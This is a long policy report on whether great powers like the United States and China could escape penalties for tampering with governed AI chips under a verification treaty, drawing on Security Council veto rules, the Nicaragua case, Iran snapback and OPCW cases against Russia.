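# Whether great powers face consequences for breaking verification regimes, and what that means for governed AI chips

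## From detected tampering to a penalty: the steps at which a powerful state can escape

A verification regime is a set of arrangements that parties to an agreement use to check whether the others are keeping it. In arms control, for example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants. In the last few years, researchers have drawn up plans for a similar regime for artificial intelligence, built around the specialised chips that companies use to train and run the largest AI systems.

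The researchers describe in great detail how to catch a cheat but have written much less about what happens afterwards, which depends a good deal on who the cheat is. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members of the UN Security Council, along with France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and any one of the five can block a substantive decision by voting against it. Whether such states face consequences when they break shared rules is an old question in international politics, and it would also apply to a regime for AI chips.

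### Governed chips and the traces of tampering

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. The hardware is the easiest to control because it is the only physical asset of the three. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its proposals on hardware for that reason. The hardware also comes from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

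A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in features that report on its use or limit it. One simple feature reports the chip's location. In the version outlined in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), servers in known places contact the chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the expected place while the real chip works somewhere else.

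The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design. It is a secure processor attached to an AI chip that proves claims about the chip's use or enforces agreed rules. It might save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the job the operator declared. It might also control which other chips the chip can exchange data with, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. An enclosure around the hardware could destroy the chip if it detected an intrusion. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

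Tampering means altering a governed chip, or the way a factory makes it, so that it misreports or escapes its limits. It can happen in the data centre, where someone opens the enclosure or tries to extract the key, or much earlier, when someone builds a flaw into the design. An inspector may later find only a broken seal, a dead chip, an empty slot, or a circuit that does not match the published plans. Such evidence suggests that somebody has interfered with a particular device since the last visit, although seals also break by accident. The inspector cannot tell from it who gave the order, and may not be able to tell what the chip was computing in the meantime.

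Stronger protection against tampering would help, but nobody has it yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge that until research advances substantially, a state could probably get around both the features inside chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems, since a chip's maker can build in a flaw. Their list of open tasks includes one as basic as scanning a finished chip to check that it matches its design.

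Inspectors could start almost at once, visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips are not moved. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip verification features. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

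This kind of verification regime detects tampering more than it prevents it. The expectation of being caught and penalized restrains a government, but better cameras strengthen only the expectation of being caught.

### Six steps from the act to its cost

Iran's nuclear programme shows how the full sequence works against a state without a veto. The history below comes from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which studied how earlier security agreements handled violations. The six steps are a way of ordering the material.

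| Step | In a case of chip tampering | In the case of Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An inspector, sensor or informant finds a sign of interference | An opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002 |
| Attribution | Investigators establish who did it and on whose behalf | The programme was the state's own |
| Formal finding | The regime's governing body rules that a party broke the agreement | The IAEA found Iran in violation of its treaty obligations |
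| Decision to act | A body with the power to punish agrees to use it | The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which chose sanctions |
| Penalty | States carry the decision out | Each UN member had to apply the sanctions at home |
| Effect | The cost changes the violator's conduct | Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a 2015 deal |

That took thirteen years. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and went on to reimpose its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran at first continued to comply. A strong state can sometimes impose a penalty without any finding of a violation. The case that matters for governed chips is the reverse, in which everyone has the evidence and no one imposes a penalty.

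Power probably helps a state least in avoiding detection. A large state can refuse inspections, as Russia did in August 2022 under New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, before suspending its participation the following February. But that refusal was obvious, and rival great powers already spend heavily on watching each other. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a violation itself, so that a state that keeps inspectors out cannot argue that they found nothing.

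A powerful state has more room to escape at the attribution step. Unlike missiles, most AI chips belong to companies rather than governments, and records of who owns them are patchy. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A government whose data centre is found to contain altered chips can blame the operator, a smuggler or a foreign intelligence service, and a larger AI industry gives it more plausible culprits. A treaty could remove much of this defence by making each state answerable for every governed chip on its territory, whoever tampered with it.

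Whether a violation is formally declared depends on the voting rules of the body that decides. New START's joint commission decided by consensus, so either Washington or Moscow could block a ruling it opposed. In January 2023, the US State Department declared Russia non-compliant in a report to Congress rather than through the commission. The IAEA's 35-member board is harder for one country to block, though 13 of its seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. If an AI body similarly reserved seats for the leading chip and AI powers, the states most likely to break the rules would help judge violations.

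The IAEA cannot punish a violator itself. It can only inform its members and the Security Council, where an accused permanent member could veto sanctions. Iran had no such veto when the Council sanctioned it. If a chip regime copied the nuclear one, a great power would be most certain to escape at this step, however strong the evidence against it.

Even if the UN decides to impose sanctions, they work only as far as each member government applies them, and a government that depends on the violator's chips, loans or customers has reason to apply them loosely. A state with a very large economy can also absorb losses that would push a smaller state to negotiate.

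Technical penalties are hard to impose on a state that has decided to cheat, even if they are meant to avoid the politics of enforcement. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include kill-switches, and their own last resort is to cut the power to an entire facility. A cheating state will disable the switch along with whatever else it alters, and inspectors cannot keep the power off in a data centre that the host government wants running. Baker and colleagues also worry about abuse, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through the chips. This is a sensible guard against one country switching off another's computers on a pretext, but if the accused is one of the parties whose approval is required, it can veto its own penalty.

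### Four kinds of consequence

A violator may suffer consequences besides penalties from an international body, and counting only those penalties makes it easy to misread cases involving great powers.

A *formal penalty* is a consequence that a treaty or its organisation lays down, such as suspension of voting rights or authorised trade retaliation. For example, Syria lost certain rights and privileges of OPCW membership after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections.

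A *reciprocal response* is another party's decision to stop complying, or to withdraw a benefit, because of the violation. The United States responded this way to Russia's conduct under New START when it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023, which it could do without anyone's permission. Retaliation of this kind can weaken the verification it is meant to protect. Both governments still promised to respect the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers, but without inspections each had a harder time confirming that the other did.

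*Reputational damage* is the loss of trust, votes, partners or sales that a state suffers because others know what it did. It is the hardest penalty to measure, since buyers who go elsewhere seldom say why. It may also be almost the only penalty when an agreement has no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no formal verification process, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

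The last kind is *loss of office or influence* in an organisation, such as a seat, a chairmanship or a say in drafting the rules. Unlike suspension, it requires no special procedure, because members can vote for somebody else in an ordinary election. At the IAEA, states risk this in the 22 board seats that members fill by election, and much less in the 13 that come with nuclear capability.

Here, *impunity* means the absence of all four. Many cases that look like impunity don't meet this demanding standard, because the state avoided a formal penalty but still faced some other consequence. For example, when Russia suspended New START, the treaty's joint commission could not rule against Russia without its consent, but Russia did lose its own inspectors' access to the United States.

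A consequence may be real and still far too small to deter anybody, so its size matters as well as its existence. To count, it must also result from the violation. Great powers quarrel about many things at once (Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for abandoning New START's inspections), so not every sanction or snub is punishment for the breach under discussion.

### Research and diplomacy in late 2026

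No agreement on governed chips exists, and the methods for verifying one are unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort.

Much of the technical literature deliberately leaves out enforcement. Scher and Thiergart place it outside their scope. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms. They study only the mechanisms, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Wasil and colleagues examine past violations but leave the response to non-compliance with AI agreements to future work.

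There is a fair case for separating verification from enforcement, since nobody can enforce a rule without knowing who broke it, and Baker and colleagues call verification essential to timely enforcement. But Scher and Thiergart assume that key decision-makers are committed to preventing major AI risks, and catching a government tampering casts doubt on its commitment.

Diplomacy has moved faster than the engineering, but more towards talks than inspections. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. More than two years passed without another official dialogue. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one in Beijing in May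 2026, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

At the US-China summit in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with a meeting due by November. It also announced a channel through which the two governments could contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it remained unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The same article reports that Trump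 had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The account mentions no means of verification. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how that would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

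None of this amounts to a verified commitment. An incident channel might help with attribution, since one government could ask the other about a suspicious event before drawing conclusions. But as the two governments have described it, the channel includes no right to enter a data centre and no procedure for ruling on what is found there. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' backing will produce "a channel rather than a process". Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries remained at odds over AI chips and export controls after Shenzhen.

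## The Security Council veto and the ways around it

If a chip treaty copied the nuclear one, and inspectors caught the United States or China tampering, the case would end up at the Security Council. The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Treaty writers send violations there because, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, whether or not it joined the treaty.

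### What a permanent member can block

Under Article 27 of the Charter, any nine votes can carry a procedural decision in the Council, but all other decisions also need the agreement of the permanent members. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

The veto does not apply to procedural matters, such as whether to hold a meeting. In March 2026, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing its committee on Iran sanctions and lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions, according to Al-Monitor's *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). A permanent member therefore cannot keep an accusation off the agenda by itself, though it can stop the Council from acting on it.

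Sanctions and military action come under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then cut off trade, transport and communications under Article 41, or use force under Article 42 if it thinks those measures inadequate. A permanent member can veto the determination or any of the measures.

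Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph of Article 52, on regional arrangements. The Council can investigate and make recommendations under Chapter VI but cannot impose sanctions, so an accused permanent member can still veto sanctions against itself. Even this narrow duty to abstain has had little effect. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its own invasion of Ukraine.

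A permanent member can also block its own suspension or expulsion from the UN. The General Assembly can suspend a state's membership rights under Article 5 only if the Council has already taken enforcement action against that state and then recommends suspension, and a permanent member could veto either step. Expulsion under Article 6 also needs the Council's recommendation. The other members cannot change these rules without that member's consent, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter.

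One penalty in the Charter does not require a Council decision. Under Article 19, a member that falls two full years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the member could not help falling behind. The permanent members are not exempt. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed that limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping missions it opposed. The Assembly then went almost an entire session without a formal vote to avoid a confrontation over whether the Soviet Union could cast one. In August 1965 the United States, which had pressed for the penalty, stopped insisting on it. Even without a veto in the way, the penalty depended on other governments being willing to apply it to a superpower.

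### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice in 1984. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument and stopped taking part in the case. In October 1985 it announced that it was withdrawing its general consent to be sued there.

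The International Court of Justice gave judgment on 27 June 1986. The judges held by eleven votes to four that they had to apply a condition the United States had attached to its consent to the court's jurisdiction, which excluded disputes under multilateral treaties such as the UN Charter. Instead, they decided the case under customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice. On the main points, they ruled by twelve votes to three that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming and training the contras, attacking Nicaraguan territory and laying the mines, and that it owed Nicaragua reparation.

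If a state wins at the Court and the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can go to the Security Council under Article 94(2) of the Charter. The Council may recommend or order measures to give effect to the judgment, but only if it "deems necessary", and the rule requiring parties to a dispute to abstain from voting does not mention Article 94. Nicaragua went to the Council that October. The draft resolution circulated by the United Nations called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed, but contained no sanctions. Security Council Report's *S/18428* records that eleven members voted in favour and the United States still vetoed it.

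The following week Nicaragua took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986) also called for compliance and passed by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. It had no visible effect on American policy. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million in new aid for the contras two days before the judgment, and the aid went ahead that autumn.

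The judges had left the amount of compensation for a later stage. Before they reached it, Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinistas in 1990 and elected Violeta Chamorro, whose coalition Washington had backed. Her government needed American aid and good relations, and in September 1991 it dropped the claim. The Court then closed the case without setting an amount.

Nicaragua had completed the hardest early steps. Investigators knew who was responsible, and an independent court had issued a binding ruling. The case failed when it came to deciding whether to act on that ruling. Nicaragua, by far the weaker party, then dropped its claim as part of repairing relations with the United States. A country that depends on American or Chinese chips might drop a tampering complaint for the same reason.

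### How Russia closed down a monitor

A permanent member can use its veto long before anyone proposes a penalty. In 2009 the Council set up a panel of experts to help its committee on North Korea sanctions. The Secretary-General appointed the panel's eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. They investigated sanctions evasion and reported twice a year. The panel's mandate had an expiry date, and the Council renewed it unanimously for fourteen years.

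In March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew the panel's mandate again, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records both sides' explanations. Russia's representative called the sanctions outdated and the panel's work biased towards the West. The American representative answered that the panel had begun, in the previous year, to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

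The American explanation fits the timing better. Despite years of complaints that the sanctions were harsh and ineffective, Russia had kept voting for the panel. The war in Ukraine was the new factor. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites a finding by the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, that Russian ships had carried eight to eleven million rounds of ammunition from North Korea to Russia since mid-2023.

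Russia could end the panel by itself because the panel would lapse unless the Council voted to renew it. The sanctions had no end date, so Russia could not lift them with a veto. Before the vote, Russia had proposed a one-year limit on the sanctions too. If the other members had agreed, any permanent member could have ended the whole regime a year later by voting against renewal.

In October 2024, eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The members are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Neither Russia nor China can veto its reports, and the first, in May 2025, was about Russia's military dealings with North Korea. The third, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers workers whom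 North Korea sends abroad in breach of a 2017 ban. It estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where the government allegedly disguises some as students.

These findings have had some consequences. In late October 2026, the eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the team relies on public sources and intelligence from its members, all of them American allies or partners. Security Council Report found that some Council members do not give it the authority of a body the Council created. Hou (2026) reported in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea calls the team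 a "ghost group".

Enforcement may also have weakened. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a human rights group in Seoul found that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. The timing suggests that losing the panel did some harm, though North Korea was evading sanctions while the panel existed, and its relations with Russia have grown much closer since.

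### What the General Assembly can do

The General Assembly can act by majority, or by two thirds on important questions, and no member can veto the result. But on matters of peace and security it can only make recommendations, which governments may follow or ignore. Under Article 12 of the UN Charter, it is not supposed to make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is dealing with, although the Assembly has come to read that limit loosely. Since its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the Assembly has claimed the right to meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures when a veto has blocked the Council from acting.

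Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate after every veto. On 1 October 2026 it discussed a Russian and Chinese veto cast two weeks earlier (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). These debates make the vetoing state defend itself in public but cannot reverse the vote.

The Assembly has more power over bodies that it created. When it founded the Human Rights Council in 2006, it provided that two thirds of those voting could suspend a member for gross and systematic violations of human rights. On 7 April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Assembly used that power to suspend Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, by 93 votes to 24. Another 58 states abstained. Abstentions do not count towards the two thirds, so the suspension was valid even though fewer than half of the UN's 193 members had voted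 for it.

Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Human Rights Council. It ran for a seat again in October 2023 and lost, with 83 votes. Russia's veto could not prevent the formal penalty or the loss of office, but both were small. Russia kept its seat on the Security Council and continued the war, and it is hard to see how losing a seat on a human rights body could have stopped it.

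### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a cleverer workaround. The Council had agreed to lift its sanctions, but Western governments wanted to be sure they could restore them if Iran broke the deal. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions, so the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on keeping them lifted, which meant that a Western veto would bring them back.

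Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure, known as snapback. A participant that believed another was in "significant non-performance" could take the complaint to the deal's joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day period. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president had to propose one. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically.

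Russia's veto could not protect Iran, because vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief would itself have brought the sanctions back. Russia needed nine votes for the resolution and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. All five permanent members accepted this rule in advance when the Council unanimously endorsed the nuclear deal in July 2015.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, so the proposal failed without a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned at the end of September.

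Snapback's voting mechanism worked as its designers intended, but Russia and China declared the result void. Russia argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had skipped the dispute procedure. Snapback had been contested before, in August 2020, when most of the Council dismissed an American attempt to use it on the grounds that the United States had left the deal two years earlier. The deal had no judge to settle such arguments. The British representative said that the procedure required only one participant's notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

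Russia and China also maintain that the Council's mandate on the issue expired in October 2025 and that its Iran sanctions committee therefore no longer exists. On that basis, they have obstructed the committee, which needs consensus to agree its reports. In March 2026 they objected to a report drafted by the United States, according to Security Council Report (2026). The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported that August that the dispute over who should chair the committee had left all the Council's committees without agreed leaders for a record eight months.

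The restored sanctions were supposed to have a panel of experts too. The Secretary-General proposed members, but the Council never approved them. In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year, and eleven members agreed. Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). They could do so because the designers had removed the veto only over the decision to restore sanctions, not over the practical work that followed. Under the Western reading, the sanctions remain in force, but no UN experts are checking compliance, and Russia and China, two of the world's largest economies, deny that the sanctions exist.

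### Where a chip treaty should send violations

Referral to the Security Council lets a permanent member veto its own punishment, and it may also protect that member's friends. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the relevant sanctions committee was still paralysed in September 2026, when the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years.

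A treaty can avoid the Security Council veto by leaving decisions to its own members, provided they do not write a new veto into it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, decides by a vote of its members. A rule that certain governments must sign any change to the chips' settings could reintroduce a veto through the technology.

Penalties decided outside the Security Council are more limited, because only the Council can order every country to cut off trade. A chip organisation could bind only its member states and withhold only what it controlled, such as votes, offices, technical help or access to new chips. For a small state, referral to the Council would remain the greater threat. A sensible treaty could keep that option and add penalties that don't require a referral.

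Some of those penalties could work like snapback. Members might receive advanced chips under licences that lapse after a finding of tampering, unless a majority votes to continue them. The accused state could not block the penalty with its own vote. But states could abuse such a clause. In the Iran deal, one permanent member could have restored the sanctions by complaining and then vetoing continued relief. A similar clause between Washington and Beijing would let each cut off the other on a pretext, so the treaty should first require a finding by the inspectors or complaints from several states. It would also need to name someone to rule on whether the trigger was valid.

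Getting the United States and China to agree would be harder. In 2015 the permanent members gave up their power to shield Iran from renewed sanctions, but Iran has no veto, and the Council had already imposed the sanctions that snapback restored. No comparable sanctions on the United States or China exist to be restored, so the two governments would have to write the penalties for their own violations before either had committed one.

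The inspectorate needs the same protection from vetoes as the penalties. Its mandate should continue until members vote to end it, and a majority should be able to appoint its staff, approve its budget and publish its reports. Otherwise a government that expects an unfavorable finding can block the mandate's renewal or refuse to agree on who the inspectors should be.

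## Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Russia has one vote, like every other member, and no veto at the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty has been in force since 1997 and forbids its 193 members to develop, keep or use chemical weapons. Since 2018, other members have accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in England and an opposition leader in Siberia, and of dropping tear gas into Ukrainian trenches. They have never imposed a formal penalty over these accusations, but since 2023 they have refused to elect Russia to the OPCW's governing council.

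### How the Convention handles a violation

The OPCW's inspectors and chemists work for its Technical Secretariat in The Hague. All the member states meet at least once a year as the Conference of the States Parties. They elect 41 members to an Executive Council, which supervises the Secretariat and deals with complaints between meetings of the Conference.

The Conference and the Council both need a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions, but they count it differently. The Conference counts only yes and no votes, so abstentions don't affect the result. The Council needs two thirds of its whole membership, or 28 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

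Under Article IX, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, which the accused government has no right to refuse. The Council can call off the inspection only if three quarters of its members agree, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

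No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably in part because an inspection that found nothing would help the accused state. A few grams of nerve agent are easy to move, and the host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land. Inspectors looking for altered chips would face the same problem if the operator had four days to swap them.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the penalties for violations. First the Council asks the offending state to correct the violation by a deadline. If it doesn't, the Conference can suspend the state's rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation. Where a banned activity may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can also recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, which each government may adopt or ignore. In cases of "particular gravity", the Conference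 must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where Russia has a veto that it lacks in the Convention's own bodies. Article VIII bars the Conference from expelling a member state.

### Salisbury

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in Salisbury. Both survived. Four months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same poison.

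Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which the organisation's experts collect samples and have them analysed for the government that invited them. The laboratories confirmed Britain's finding that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and found that it was very pure. The OPCW did not investigate where the poison came from or who had used it. Britain argued that part of the case itself, using police work and intelligence. In September 2018, British prosecutors charged two men whom the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

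Russia denied the accusations and complained that Britain had shut it out of the investigation. In April 2018 it asked the Executive Council to approve a joint inquiry. Six members voted for it, 15 against, and 17 abstained. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW's director-general replied that its chemists had put a BZ precursor into a control sample to test the laboratories. That month, Dutch officers caught four Russian intelligence agents outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and sent them home.

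More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials, and the United States and the European Union later added sanctions. OPCW members changed the organization's rules but did not punish Russia. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria and help any other member identify those behind a chemical attack on its own territory. In November 2019, with Russia's agreement, they added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of banned chemicals.

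### Navalny

Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia to Moscow in August 2020. After two days in a Russian hospital, he was flown to Berlin for treatment, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. Its experts took their own samples from Navalny that September and found that he had been exposed to a chemical from the Novichok family. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, note that this agent was not on the Convention's list, but using it was still banned because the Convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

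Once again the OPCW did not name a culprit. Under the 2018 rule, only Russia could have asked for help in finding the attackers, because the attack had taken place there. Russia said its doctors had found no poison and accused Germany of withholding the evidence. It invited the OPCW to send experts, but the two sides never agreed on the terms of a visit.

In April 2021, 58 members issued a statement condemning the poisoning. That October, 45 of them used Article IX to put formal questions to Moscow. Russia replied with more than 200 pages, according to *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington. FDD dismisses the contents as denials and misinformation, and regards the exercise as a "meaningless procedural request". Western governments sanctioned Russian officials and a chemical research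 institute over the attack, again outside the OPCW.

The Article IX procedure obliges an accused state to answer, but it provides no judge to decide whether the answer is honest. If the answer is false, the states that asked must either escalate or drop the matter. The states that questioned Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny did not escalate.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Police in many countries use CS, a common tear gas, against rioters. The Convention allows this but forbids armies to use CS as a method of warfare. The gas drives soldiers out of cover and into the line of fire, and troops under attack can't tell at once whether they are breathing an irritant or something deadlier.

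On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone approach and something hit the bottom of their trench. A soldier went to look and found a silver canister and smelled something pungent. His eyes watered for about five minutes. Ukrainian investigators collected the canister and two soil samples two days later, and Ukraine asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit.

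The OPCW (2024) reported that its team checked the seals on the samples, the metadata of the photographs and videos, and the messages on witnesses' phones, and concluded that nobody had broken the chain of custody. Two laboratories separately found CS in the canister and in the soil beside it. The canister carried Cyrillic markings, and the opposing troops were about eight kilometres away.

In a second report, in February 2025, the OPCW (2025) found CS or related compounds in every grenade that Ukraine had collected from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the gas was found in all three incidents examined, and the OPCW still did not identify who was responsible.

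Reuters reported that the first team of inspectors had no mandate to assign blame. Cyrillic letters on a grenade also don't show which army dropped it, because both sides read Cyrillic. The soldiers in the trench were Ukrainian, which points strongly towards Russia, but a cautious government can call that an inference.

SpaceWar reported that the United States and Britain have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The published laboratory findings from the trenches in Ukraine concern CS and do not confirm this more serious charge.

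In November 2026, Ukraine gave the OPCW a 79-page national investigation of the Illinka attack that blamed Russian troops, and the organisation circulated it to members at Ukraine's request. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 35 countries and the EU welcomed the investigation, while Russia's envoy claimed that it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia says that Ukraine is the side using toxic chemicals. It has asked for a technical assistance visit of its own, which it expects in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026).

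### Why members suspended Syria and not Russia

Members have suspended a state only once. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria joined the Convention in 2013, promised to give up its chemical weapons and went on using them. Quinn and Masterson trace the steps that followed:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Members create a team to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria |
| April 2020 | The team finds the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017 |
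| July 2020 | The Executive Council gives Syria 90 days to declare its weapons and facilities |
| October 2020 | The director-general confirms that Syria has made no progress |
| 12 April 2021 | The team attributes a fourth attack, with chlorine, to the Syrian air force |
| 21 April 2021 | The Conference suspends Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office |

France led the final step, backed by 46 other members. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. Because abstentions did not count, the motion won 85 per cent of the votes counted.

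The organisation's own investigators had named Syria's air force, so governments that did not want to take sides could say they were following the investigators. The organisation has made no similar finding against Russia. A member that voted to suspend Russia now would be relying on British, German or Ukrainian conclusions, and many members consider those governments parties to the dispute.

Ukraine might be able to change that, because the attacks took place on its territory and the 2018 rule allows it to ask for the Secretariat's help in identifying the attackers. Arms Control Today reported in 2024 that the OPCW needed a "specific substantiated request" from a member before it could formally act on chemical weapons use, and that it was unclear whether the evidence would meet that standard. By November 2026 Ukraine was publicly urging the organisation to establish who was responsible.

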